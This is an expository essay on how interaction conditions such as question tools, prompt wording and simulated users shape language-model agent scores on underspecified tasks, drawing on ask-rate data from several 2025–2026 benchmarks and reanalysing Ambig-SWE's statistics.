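# Making interaction conditions comparable across language models in agent evaluations

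## What an interaction condition is and how it affects a score

In an agent evaluation, a language model works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a terminal, a search engine or a message to the user, and a program or a judge grades the result. Most evaluators write instructions that contain everything the model needs. Some leave some information out on purpose and let the model ask for it, since people seldom describe a task completely when they hand it over. The score on such a test depends on both how well the model works and whether it asks, and models differ greatly in whether they ask. The interaction condition is everything in the test that determines whether, when and how the model can question the user. It consists of the model's tools, the wording of its prompt, the limit on questions and the rules for answering them.

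A language model working in this way is an agent, and the software around it (prompts, tools, step limits, automatic replies) is the harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. The harness can change scores considerably. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects scores on SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairs to real software. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. That 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point gap between the best and worst of six leading models in the standardised harness. The interaction condition is one part of the harness.

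### A vague bug report

Suppose a user writes to a coding agent: "The export crashes on some customer files. Please fix it." The user has seen an error message about a character that the program cannot decode, but did not think to include it. This task is underspecified because it lacks information that the agent needs to complete it correctly. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defines a task as underspecified when missing information would stop an expert from producing a working solution. Underspecification differs from ambiguity, where a request has several readings and the agent could complete any of them. The bug report has only one reading, but it leaves out a fact about the case that the agent needs.

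Test designers ordinarily treat such a gap as a defect. Anthropic gives the example of a task that asks for a script without naming a file path, while the grading tests check for the script at one particular path. An agent can fail that task through no fault of its own. An evaluator who wants to study interaction creates the gap deliberately and makes the missing fact available, usually by giving it to a second language model, the user simulator, which answers the agent's questions.

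The interaction condition also includes the simulator's rules. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave their simulator the original task and the text they had removed from it, and told it to answer only questions about the removed text. It responds to any other question by telling the agent to use its best judgement. Without such a rule, even an irrelevant question might lead the simulator to reveal all the removed text. Simulators can also invent details. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) had simulated users of different ages and backgrounds request the same web tasks in their own words. They found that 78% of the simulator's answers added details absent from the task and 9% included details that conflicted with it, with some answers doing both.

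### Four steps from gap to benefit

For the error message to help, the agent has to notice that something is missing, decide to ask about it rather than guess, and ask a question that the error message answers ("What does the crash report say?" would work, but "Which version of Python do you use?" would not). It then has to use the answer by going to the code that reads the files and handling the odd characters there, even if it already had another fix in mind. If the agent misses any step and does not guess right, the tests fail, and the grader records the same failure whichever step it missed.

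The steps do come apart in practice. On noticing, *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) makes the basic point that a model that cannot tell what is missing will not ask for it. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed details such as the time period or the exact technical term from questions to three deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports. All three most often answered with no sign of having noticed. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. (They had search tools but no tool for messaging the user, so asking meant handing back a question in place of a report.)

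In plain question answering, too, models can notice that a question is ambiguous without asking for clarification. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten older models, from around the time of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, on 1,000 questions. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models correctly flagged about 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When given the questions to answer, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. The real gap is probably a bit smaller, because many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, so some of their correct flags reflect a tendency to say "yes". But *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports a similar gap in reasoning models, which may detect that a question lacks essential information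 and still finish with a definite answer. Training narrowed this gap but didn't close it.

Agents that can ask the user questions do not always ask useful ones. Of the 609 questions that agents asked users in PersonaCUABench, 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, 53% concerned something the user had already said, and the rest had no bearing on any requirement. Even when agents asked about an omitted requirement, they often failed to meet it. They met it in 10 of 33 cases on tasks that involved gathering information, and in 14 of 20 on tasks that involved an action such as a booking. These counts are small, but they show that an agent can receive an answer and still not act on it correctly.

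A single success rate combines all of this with skill at the task. It can favour an agent that skips the steps, since a lucky guess earns the same credit as a good question. Li, Wu and Chang (2026) object to pass-rate benchmarks for this reason in *ClarEval* and score questions separately from code. One of their measures is the share of missing technical details that the agent has recovered by the end of the conversation.

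### Same opportunity, different exposure

The opportunity to ask a question, the decision to ask it and the benefit from the answer are easy to confuse. The evaluator controls the opportunity, and the model makes the decision. The benefit depends on the question, the simulator's answer and how the model uses that answer.

In PersonaCUABench, models with the same opportunity to ask the user questions differed widely in how often they did so. Nine models worked in one browser harness, with the same tools and the same limit of five questions per task. When simulated users requested an action, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra asked at least one question in 53.5% of runs and Grok 4.6 in 2.8%. Grok 4.6 therefore almost never drew on the user's knowledge, though it had the same permission to ask.

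The same prompt affects models so differently because permission to ask questions only matters to a model that is inclined to ask, and that inclination comes from training. Su and Cardie suspect that human raters reward answers that look helpful, and that models therefore learn not to express doubt. The prompt's wording also affects how often a model asks. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one version of a test that the user was very busy and in another that the user was waiting for questions. The model had the same tool in both versions, but across 300 trials it asked 124 questions in the first and 266 in the second.

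An agent can also ask far more often without scoring higher. When Li, Cao and colleagues required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, the share of runs with a question rose from 38% to 100%, but average task completion on the simulated users' requests went from 0.434 to 0.421, a change within the noise. Part of the reason is that missing information alone explained few of the lost points. Across all nine models, of the runs that scored lower than runs given the original, complete request, only 17% lost points solely because the user had left something out. More often, the agent had been told the requirement and still got it wrong. Asking more should make a bigger difference on a test where missing facts cause most of the failures.

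An invented example shows how unequal exposure affects a comparison. Models A and B each attempt 100 underspecified tasks under the same prompt, which permits questions. They are equally good, each solving 30% of such tasks without the missing fact and 70% with it. Every question is answered with the missing fact. A asks on 80 tasks and B on none.

- A solves 70% of its 80 informed tasks, which is 56, and 30% of the other 20, which is 6. It scores 62%.
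- B solves 30% of 100 tasks. It scores 30%.

A appears to be twice as good as B, but the entire 32-point gap comes from A asking for the missing fact. If B instead solved 40% of tasks without that fact and 80% with it, B would be better than A at either level of information but would still score lower, 40% to 62%.

The arithmetic assumes that A asks questions on a random set of tasks. Suppose the 20 tasks on which A asked no questions were all ones it could solve without asking. It would solve those 20 and 50 of the other 80, for a score of 70%, the same as if it had asked every time. So an ask rate (the share of tasks on which a model asks at least one question) below 100% is not a fault in itself.

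Pu and colleagues report a real case much like the invented one. They removed information from SWE-bench Pro tasks and ran four models from late 2025 with and without a tool for asking the user. Each score is the percentage of tasks that a model solved in at least one of three attempts. The last column counts attempts, not tasks.

| Model | Incomplete task, no user | Incomplete task, user available | Complete task | Attempts with a question |
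|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 69 | 91 | 88 | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69 | 73 | 93 | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 79 | 96 | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73 | 72 | 87 | 0% |

GPT-5.2 ties for last with no user and leads by 12 points when one is available, though two of the other three models do better on complete tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, in the last row, never asked anything, so the user cannot explain any change in its results. Yet its average partial-credit score rose by 7 points when the tool was available. Partial-credit gains of that size are therefore weak evidence that a user helped. GPT-5.2's 22-point gain in tasks solved is harder to attribute to noise.

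### The floor and the ceiling

Two reference scores make these numbers easier to interpret. The no-interaction floor is a model's score on the underspecified tasks when it cannot ask for the missing information. The full-information ceiling is its score when it has all the information from the start. In the first version of the invented example, both models have a floor of 30 and a ceiling of 70. B scores 30, the same as its floor, and A scores 62, which is 32 of the 40 points from floor to ceiling.

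The floor is usually well above zero, because agents can often work out or guess what is missing. An agent with the vague bug report might try the export on a few odd files, reproduce the crash and read the error message. Pu and colleagues sorted their 100 altered SWE-bench Pro tasks by running agents on them. Without the missing information, the agents always failed on 31 tasks, had mixed results on 34, and reliably filled the gap themselves on 35. This mix largely explains floors of 69 to 79.

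Guessing can also raise a score. In *EA-Bench*, Xu, Wan and Zhao (2026) gave agents office tasks with missing, redundant or conflicting information and checked whether each success rested on information the agent had obtained. On the easier tasks, 22.7% of successes did not. In some of these cases the agent had failed to read the relevant files, so asking the user was not always the remedy. In all of them, the agent got credit for an answer it had no good grounds for.

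The ceiling also needs careful interpretation. On another set of tasks, which test the use of many software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 100 with full information, 47 with information removed and 78 once it could ask, so it recovered 31 of the 53 points it had lost. But the score of 100 is partly due to selection, because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that Opus 4.5 and two other models had each solved at least once in three attempts. A model can also score above its ceiling, as GPT-5.2 does in the table. The 100 incomplete versions came from 75 original tasks, so some originals count more than once and the two scores cover slightly different mixes of tasks.

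### Two questions an evaluator may be asking

Optional asking, a condition in which the model may ask questions but doesn't have to, is the right test for an evaluator who wants to know how a model handles an incomplete request on its own. The fact that B asked no questions is then a meaningful result, since B should behave in roughly the same way when a user gives it a vague bug report and the same freedom.

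Or the evaluator may want to know what a model can do once it interacts. B's 30% is then almost no evidence either way, because B never received the missing facts. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) makes a similar distinction for harnesses. An evaluation of a deployed system includes its harness, while a claim about the underlying model requires tests across several harnesses. The estimated agreement between harnesses in how they ranked the same models on the same tasks ranged from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another, on a scale of 0 to 1.

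To answer this second question about A and B, an evaluator has to get the missing information to both, either by making B ask for it or by giving B the facts. In Vijayvargiya and colleagues' study, one model repeatedly passed up chances to ask questions, so they gave it a prompt with a mandatory question step. They reasoned that its scores would otherwise not be comparable with the other models' scores.

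## How often models ask when asking is optional

Before changing the interaction condition for one model, an evaluator needs to know how often each model asks when asking is optional. Vijayvargiya and colleagues measured this in a separate experiment. They took issues (bug reports and feature requests) from SWE-bench Verified, a collection from real Python projects in which human annotators had judged each issue complete enough to work on. For each issue, the agent received at random either the full text or a brief summary without the important details. Ideally, an agent would ask about nearly all the summaries and almost none of the full issues.

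The agent also received one of three instructions:

- Neutral: make sure you have the necessary information, ask short, targeted questions if anything is unclear, and otherwise go ahead without unnecessary questions.
- Moderate encouragement: check carefully for gaps before attempting a solution, and skip questions only if you are absolutely sure the details are complete.
- Strong encouragement: your success depends on having all the relevant details, even minor ambiguities can matter, and clarifying questions always take priority unless you are 100% certain you need none.

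The researchers counted only questions in the agent's first three turns, reasoning that models that fail to engage with the user early rarely recover. The table gives the ask rates in percent. The first number in each pair is for summaries, where the agent should ask, and the second is for full issues, where it shouldn't need to.

| Model | Released | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
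| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 56 / 8 | 58 / 10 | 82 / 3 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 2025 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 2024 | 19 / 0 | 91 / 24 | 90 / 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2024 | 3 / 0 | 10 / 2 | 34 / 6 |
| Deepseek-v2 | 2024 | 69 / 30 | 17 / 8 | 6 / 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2024 | 43 / 46 | 91 / 95 | 94 / 93 |

Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions under any of the three instructions, which means it missed every underspecified issue. It does about as well on SWE-bench as Claude Sonnet 4, so weak programming ability does not explain this. Sonnet 4 was the best at telling underspecified issues from full ones. Its miss rate, the share of underspecified issues on which it failed to ask, fell from 0.44 under the neutral instruction to 0.18 under strong encouragement, where it asked questions on only 3% of the full issues.

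Llama 3.1 asked questions almost regardless of need. Encouragement roughly doubled its ask rate on both the summaries and the full issues, so the extra questions don't indicate that the model noticed more gaps. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found something similar in question answering, where prompted models either asked for clarification on every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Deepseek-v2 asked less as the encouragement grew, and its ask rate on the summaries fell from 69% to 6%. Vijayvargiya and colleagues call this counterintuitive and offer no explanation.

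These figures measure only early asking. In a related test where the prompt told models to ask, the two Claude Sonnet models tended to explore the code first and then ask about what they could not find there. An agent that does this without being told to might ask its first question on the tenth turn and be counted as not asking. The summaries also omit an unusual amount of the original issue, including error messages and code snippets. When a user forgets a single detail, the agent has much less of a hint that something is missing, so ask rates on everyday requests could well be lower.

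### Three hundred sessions with a question tool

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, counted questions over whole sessions. They gave incomplete tasks to three models from late 2025. The tasks came from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office work in a simulated software company, and the models could question a simulated user through a tool called ask_user. Each model completed 100 sessions, spread over seven underlying tasks. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

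Gulati and colleagues describe these sessions as unscripted, but they added a note to the prompt saying that the task might lack critical information and that the model should use the tool to ask for any missing details. Gemini 3 Flash asked nothing in 100 sessions, even with this note in its prompt.

When GPT-5.2 asked questions, its first came on average 43% of the way through the session, while Sonnet 4.5's came halfway through. In a session of 20 actions, a count limited to three turns would miss these first questions, which would come around the ninth or tenth action. Sonnet 4.5 asked exactly one question each time, while GPT-5.2 averaged 1.7.

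GPT-5.2, which asked more often, succeeded in only 3% of its sessions, compared with 11% for Sonnet 4.5. This is weak evidence about the value of asking, because the tasks are very hard (even with complete instructions, the models solved at most 29% of any type within three attempts) and the two models differ in many ways besides how often they ask.

Pu and colleagues added an identically worded nudge to the prompts of five models from late 2025 and tested them on three kinds of task. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which the agent asked at least one question. They report no figure for Opus 4.5 on code repair.

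| Model | Tool use (MCP-Atlas) | Office work (TheAgentCompany) | Code repair (SWE-bench Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 87 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73 | 48 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73 | 79 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63 | 18 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 32 | 0 |

With the same tool and the same nudge, Sonnet 4.5 asked in 79% of office-work attempts and 11% of code-repair attempts. It asked over four times as often as Gemini 3 Pro on office work, but about as often on code repair. So an evaluator can't look up a single ask rate for a model and correct for it.

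Two studies can find very different asking rates even on the same benchmark. For office work, Pu and colleagues found rates of 87% for GPT-5.2, 79% for Sonnet 4.5 and 32% for Gemini 3 Flash, while Gulati and colleagues found 52%, 23% and 0%. Gulati and colleagues used a subset of Pu and colleagues' tasks, and the set-ups probably differed in other ways too. The three models ranked in the same order in both studies. In a comparison of prompting strategies, Pu and colleagues also report a lower rate of 73% for GPT-5.2 on these tasks. Its rate in that comparison ranged from 68% when the agent had to review its own work to 80% when it had to write a plan first.

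Newer models differ just as widely, as the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 in PersonaCUABench showed. In May 2026, Trinh, Luu and colleagues found in *HiL-Dynamics* that coding agents built on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.1 all asked sparingly in their default configurations. For smaller models, *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) reports the number of questions instead of the ask rate. Under one prompt, Mistral Small averaged six questions, Qwen3.5-27B four and Gemma 4 26B two.

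### Why encouragement is not a common scale

In Vijayvargiya and colleagues' experiment, stronger encouragement did not raise every model's ask rate, and it changed the order of the models. Deepseek-v2 asked about more summaries than any other model under the neutral instruction, but about fewer than any except Qwen 3 Coder under strong encouragement. Claude Sonnet 3.5's ask rate rose from 19% to 91% between the neutral and moderate instructions and rose no further under strong encouragement. The rate for its successor, Sonnet 4, barely changed between the neutral and moderate instructions and responded only to strong encouragement. Sonnet 4 asked about three times as often as Sonnet 3.5 under the neutral wording but much less often under the moderate wording, so an evaluator who used only one of these wordings could rank the two models either way.

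The wordings also differ in content as well as strength. The neutral one includes a warning against unnecessary questions. The moderate one requires the agent to be sure nothing is missing before it can skip asking. The strong one links asking questions to success. A model might respond to any one of these and ignore the others.

Trinh and colleagues found a similar mismatch in newer agents. In one variant they told the agents that they "MUST ask" and would fail the task otherwise. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.5, went from an average of 0.5 questions per attempt to 4.7. The share of tasks it solved at least once in three attempts rose from 7% to 53%. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, asked only 0.9 more questions on average under the same wording and solved 12% of the tasks. It responded better to the removal of an exemption. The original instruction had let agents skip a question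 if they believed the answer was somewhere in the code, and without that exemption Claude Code asked questions it would otherwise have tried to settle for itself. The same change brought Codex no further gain. (The two agents differ in both model and harness, so this comparison can't show which of the two is responsible.)

Within a single model, wording can affect how often it asks in a fairly orderly way. In Pu and colleagues' test with a busy user and a waiting one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took account of both its need for the missing information and the user's time. On tool-use tasks where agents had always failed without that information, it averaged 0.99 questions per attempt with the waiting user. On tasks where agents could reliably fill the gap themselves, it averaged 0.22 with the busy user. An evaluator can use wording to study how Sonnet 4.5 weighs the burden of interrupting someone,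 but the same wording won't make another model ask equally often.

Finding a wording for each model that produces the same ask rate would not be enough either. Under moderate encouragement, Llama 3.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 both asked questions on about 91% of the underspecified summaries. But Llama also asked on about 95% of the full issues, compared with about 24% for Sonnet 3.5, so only Sonnet 3.5's asking depended much on whether information was missing.

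### Possible causes

The usual explanation for low ask rates is that developers train agents on tasks that reward finishing without help. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) describes current agents as largely optimised for autonomous execution, and Li and colleagues argue in *ClarEval* that existing benchmarks encourage models to guess what the user wants. Both claims are plausible, but they are assertions rather than findings.

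*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) provides some indirect experimental support. It reports on a 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combined the share of its questions that were relevant with the share of gaps they resolved. The model got better at seeking help and at the tasks themselves, and the gains carried over to other kinds of task. So training can instil a habit of asking, which makes it more plausible that training without such a reward fails to instil the habit or weakens it. The result doesn't establish that this happened to Qwen 3 Coder or Gemini 3 Flash. A direct test would compare one model's ask rates under the same prompt before and after its training on self-contained tasks.

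Two other results suggest that models ask too few questions more from habit than from a lack of ability or thought. In *Ask or Assume?*, separating the detection of missing information from coding raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's resolve rate on underspecified issues (the share whose tests pass after the agent's change) from 61.2% to 69.4%. The model can probably notice more gaps than it acts on while coding. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) found that letting models think before answering could improve their code but did not lead them to ask more questions. It tested models including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and nearly all of them asked fewer questions than the tasks required.

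Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest a more specific cause for Qwen 3 Coder's silence, which is that it follows a fixed routine for SWE-bench-style problems. Besides the silence itself, they note that in the test where the prompt required questions, it often searched the code and found the same files the simulated user had already told it to change. In that test, it solved 52% of the issues where it had obtained file locations and 55% of the others, while the other five models all did better with the locations than without. The two groups of issues may have differed in difficulty, and the explanation is based on reading one model's transcripts, so I consider it suggestive at best.

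Pu and colleagues' results on code repair fit this idea, since all four models they tested asked less often there than on the other two kinds of task. But code also gives an agent more chances to find the missing information itself. On the 31 repair tasks that agents had always failed when Pu and colleagues sorted them, Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% without a user and 48% with one, while GPT-5.2 solved none without a user and 71% with one. Sonnet 4.5 probably didn't ask for some answers that would have helped, but it asked less partly because it needed them less.

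The harness can also suppress questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues ran their agents in OpenHands, an open-source framework. OpenHands' *Evaluation Harness* documents the function used for SWE-bench, which replies in place of the user when an agent writes a message instead of running a command. The reply tells the agent to continue with whatever approach it thinks suitable and that it "SHOULD NEVER ASK FOR HUMAN HELP". After repeated messages, it also gives the agent a command for giving up. OpenHands has since replaced this harness with a newer one.

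The agent sees this reply only after writing a message, so the reply cannot explain why a model never asks a first question, though it could well discourage a second. An evaluator who adds a user simulator to such a harness has to replace the function that produces the reply, or the agent will be told not to ask after its first question. A model trained with replies like this might learn not to ask at all, but the documentation covers evaluation and provides no evidence about training.

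Trinh and colleagues offer better evidence that the harness matters. Claude Code, Codex and Google's Antigravity all have built-in tools for questioning the user, but the agents seldom used them, in some cases because the harness strongly discouraged or blocked questions once the agent moved from planning to implementation. All the agents asked much more often when the researchers added guidance on asking and a question tool of their own. Because the researchers made several changes at once, the share of the increase due to lifting those restrictions is unknown. But the models stayed the same, so the prompts and tools around a model are the best-supported of these causes.

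Some of the models' apparent reluctance to ask may come from the test's instructions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues report that models almost never interact without explicit prompting, but their prompt for that condition never mentions that the user can answer questions. It lists five steps, from exploring the code to checking edge cases, and none of them is to ask the user. This omission could explain the result for every model except Qwen 3 Coder, which asked no questions even when the instructions invited them.

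## The mandatory clarification step in Ambig-SWE

Vijayvargiya and colleagues wanted to measure whether interacting with the user helps agents solve underspecified tasks, but Qwen 3 Coder's tendency not to ask questions made this difficult. They therefore strengthened the requirement to ask in Qwen 3 Coder's prompt and left the prompt unchanged for the other five models. The unchanged prompt already made asking the first step.

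### How the researchers removed information

Ambig-SWE uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write a brief summary of each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The summaries were meant to convey the general problem but be too abstract for a coding agent to solve the issue from them. On average, 18% of the words in a full issue reappear in its summary. Some of that loss comes from brevity, but specifics were lost more than the rest. The average summary keeps 8.5% of the full issue's named entities, and the median keeps 3%.

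Summaries differ in how much they omit. One describes a method that fails on byte input in Python 3, although a similar method accepts both text and bytes. It leaves out the method's name, `Header.fromstring`, which the simulated user can supply. Another summary names the faulty class, `InheritDocstrings`, and explains that it checks for functions and so misses properties. An agent can search the code for that name and probably fix the bug without asking anything.

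Real issues are sometimes this vague. Ambig-SWE cites one from SymPy, a mathematics library, that contains little more than a request to implement ASCII printing for singularity functions. It also cites one from Django, a web framework, that includes the names of the functions and command-line flag involved and a link to an earlier discussion. The summaries are much more like the SymPy issue than the Django one.

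### Full, Hidden and Interaction

Each model attempted the issues in three settings.

| Setting | What the agent receives | What the simulated user knows |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Complete issue and developer hints | No user |
| Hidden | Summary | No user |
| Interaction | Summary | Complete issue, developer hints and the files to change |

The hints, which come with the dataset, are comments that developers exchanged about the issue. Ambig-SWE adds them to widen the gap between Full and Hidden. Hidden is the no-interaction floor, and Full is the full-information ceiling. In all three settings, the agent works inside OpenHands on a copy of the project and has a limited number of steps. The harness then applies the agent's changes to a fresh copy and runs the tests for that issue.

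Full is not a strict upper bound on performance, because the simulated user knows which files need changing and the Full prompt doesn't list them. An agent that asks where to look could in principle do better than one given the complete issue. The researchers gave the simulated user the file locations because these are useful on every issue, while the value of other details varies. This let them check whether an agent had obtained the locations and whether it did better with them.

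The simulator plays a GitHub user who has reported the problem. It is instructed to answer questions that relate directly to the information it has, to be concise, and to stop after three turns. If a question is unrelated or the simulator is unsure, it replies that it doesn't have that information. Llama 3.1 got this reply when it asked about known workarounds for the `InheritDocstrings` bug, as did Deepseek-v2 when it asked for existing tests that demonstrated the bug. Claude Haiku 3.5 asked where the class was and received the file path.

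Ambig-SWE identifies two ways these settings may mislead. The simulated user is a language model trained to be helpful, so it may be more forthcoming than a real user. The tested models may also have seen some of the solutions in training, which would raise their scores in Hidden.

### The standard Interaction prompt

The Full and Hidden prompts list the same five steps, from exploring the code to checking edge cases, and neither mentions a user who can answer questions.

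The Interaction prompt makes three additions:

- It tells the agent that the description is incomplete and that the user has "some hidden details that are helpful". The agent should ask specific questions to get them.
- It puts asking at the top of the list of steps, ahead of exploring the code. The agent may also ask later if it runs into a problem.
- It warns that turns are limited and adds: "Do NOT interact with me more than three times".

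The limit is on exchanges, not questions, so an agent can ask several questions in one message. Most did, and the average ranged from 2.6 questions per interaction for Llama 3.1 to 6.0 for Qwen 3 Coder.

Ambig-SWE labels this the prompt "with Mandatory Interaction" in its appendix. Unlike with optional asking, the agent doesn't have to notice that anything is missing or decide whether a question is worthwhile. But the harness doesn't enforce the first step, so an agent can skip it and start editing code, and the warning about limited turns gives it some reason to do so.

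### The extra phase for Qwen 3 Coder

Qwen 3 Coder often skipped clarification even when critical information was missing, and Ambig-SWE attributes this to the model's fixed SWE-bench routine. The paper kept the standard instructions and added a separate clarification phase, in which Qwen had to output only clarifying questions and wait for the reply before starting on the problem.

The two versions give the model much the same instructions, but the standard prompt makes it easier to skip asking questions. Asking is the first of six steps in that prompt, and the other five are a routine that a model trained on such tasks already knows. A model can start at the second step and still follow most of the prompt. The extra phase rules this out on the first turn, because any command or edit would violate the instruction to output only questions.

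Ambig-SWE requires this phase because without it Qwen falls back on working alone, "invalidating cross-model comparison". Like model B in the invented example, Qwen would have scored close to its floor because it lacked answers to use. This reasoning is sound for comparing how models use answers. The phase also hides Qwen's reluctance to ask, but Ambig-SWE measures that in a separate experiment on ask rates.

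In one transcript from the Hidden setting, where Qwen had no user to ask, the issue concerned how a program interprets two-digit years in dates. Qwen recalled internet standards and common conventions, decided that the program's fixed cutoff at 70 was the problem, and wrote a correct fix. Ambig-SWE notes that other models in this setting usually had to find a solution by exploring the code, and suggests that Qwen may have learned a lot about software standards in training. Qwen may also have seen this exact fix in training, and one transcript isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Either way, a model that can often succeed like this has less reason to ask for clarification.

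*Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026), a follow-up study, separates asking from coding for every model it compares. One model writes the questions, a simulated user answers them, and a fixed coding agent then starts work with the answers, so the coding agent never has to decide whether to ask. The agent solved 43.8% of complete issues and 23.7% of versions with one to three kinds of information removed. With questions from an 8-billion-parameter model trained to write them, it solved 36.8%, about the same as with GPT-5's questions, although the small model asked 3.0 questions per issue and GPT-5 asked 5.1. The coding agent is the same throughout, so differences between the question-writing models' results reflect only their questions. Unlike the standard Interaction prompt in Ambig-SWE, this setup doesn't allow questions about problems that only come up during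 the work.

### How much interaction recovered

Vijayvargiya and colleagues report each model's Interaction score as a share of its Full score. They also test whether each model did better in Interaction than in Hidden, and better in Full than in Interaction. Each test gives a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the setting had no effect.

| Model | Interaction as share of Full | p, Hidden vs Interaction | p, Interaction vs Full |
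|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54% | 0.0023 | 3.87 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Deepseek-v2 | 59% | 0.0023 | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | up to 80% | 2.18 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.65 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | up to 80% | 8.55 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 1.28 × 10⁻¹² |
| Qwen 3 Coder | – | 6.87 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 5.46 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89% | 0.032 | 9.0 × 10⁻²⁹ |

Qwen 3 Coder's share is blank because it depends on which of two conflicting scores is right. All twelve p-values are below the usual threshold of 0.05. On the face of it, every model gained from interacting with the user, but none gained as much as it would have from the complete issue. The largest relative gain over Hidden was 74%, which would, for example, take a model from solving 20% of issues to about 35%.

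Measuring Interaction performance as a share of Full performance overstates how much a model gains from the user, because it counts issues the model could already solve without the user. A model that solved 30% of issues in Hidden, 30% in Interaction and 40% in Full would "recover" 75% of its Full performance despite gaining nothing from the user. The share of the gap between Hidden and Full that interaction closes doesn't have this flaw, and the p-values are enough to calculate it for the four older models.

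The researchers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares results in pairs, here the same issue in two settings. When each result is either solved or not solved, the test reduces to a simple formula. Let b be the number of issues that the model solved only in the setting with more information, and c the number that it solved only in the other one. Issues with the same result in both settings drop out, and the test statistic is

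z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

A larger z means a smaller p-value. For Claude Sonnet 3.5, the p-value for Interaction versus Full is 1.28 × 10⁻¹², which corresponds to z = 7. The formula gives this z when b = 49 and c = 0. Each of the other seven p-values for the older models also matches a whole-number b with c = 0, to every digit given. The table shows these reconstructed numbers, which do not appear in the paper.

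| Model | Extra issues solved, Hidden to Interaction | Extra issues solved, Interaction to Full | Share of gap closed by interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 20 | 29% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 8 | 25 | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 57 | 35 | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 77 | 49 | 61% |

By this measure, the two Claude models got a little over 60% of the possible benefit, and the other two got about a quarter. Deepseek-v2 has a higher share of Full than Llama 3.1 but scores slightly lower here. The counts and reported shares imply that Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved roughly 24% of issues in Hidden, 39% in Interaction and 49% in Full. Llama 3.1 solved roughly 3%, 5% and 9%, so its 54% share of Full comes from low solve rates in both settings.

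The zeros are suspicious, though, because they would mean that in eight comparisons no model solved an issue with less information and failed it with more. Agents' results vary from run to run even when nothing relevant has changed, so a few such reversals are almost certain among 500 issues. Most likely, Ambig-SWE ran the test on lists built from the totals, without matching the results issue by issue. In that case, the differences in the table would still be right, but the p-values would be too small.

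This matters little for the Claude models, whose gains of 57 and 77 issues would remain significant even with many reversals, but it does matter for Llama 3.1 and Deepseek-v2. If either model had solved 16 issues only in Interaction and 8 only in Hidden, the net gain would still be 8, but the p-value would rise from 0.002 to 0.051. The evidence that the user helped these two models is therefore weak.

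### Two sets of scores for the newer models

Ambig-SWE reports conflicting scores for Qwen 3 Coder and Claude Sonnet 4. The text gives 46% for Qwen and 41.8% for Sonnet 4. However, a table that divides the issues by whether the agent obtained file locations from the user implies overall scores of about 55% for Qwen and 62% for Sonnet 4, which reverses their order.

Rounding can't explain the difference. Qwen's overall score should lie between the 52% it solved with the locations and the 55% it solved without them, but it is 46%. The table might leave out some runs, such as ones that ended in an error. But to explain the gap, it would have to omit at least 82 of Qwen's failures and 163 of Sonnet 4's, which is a lot out of 500 runs each.

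The reported share of the Full score supports the table. If Sonnet 4 scored 62% in Interaction, and this was 89% of its Full score, its Full score was about 70%. If it scored 41.8% in Interaction, its Full score would be only 47%, slightly below the reconstructed figure for its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.5. That is hard to believe, especially because the two newer models ran in a later version of OpenHands with more steps.

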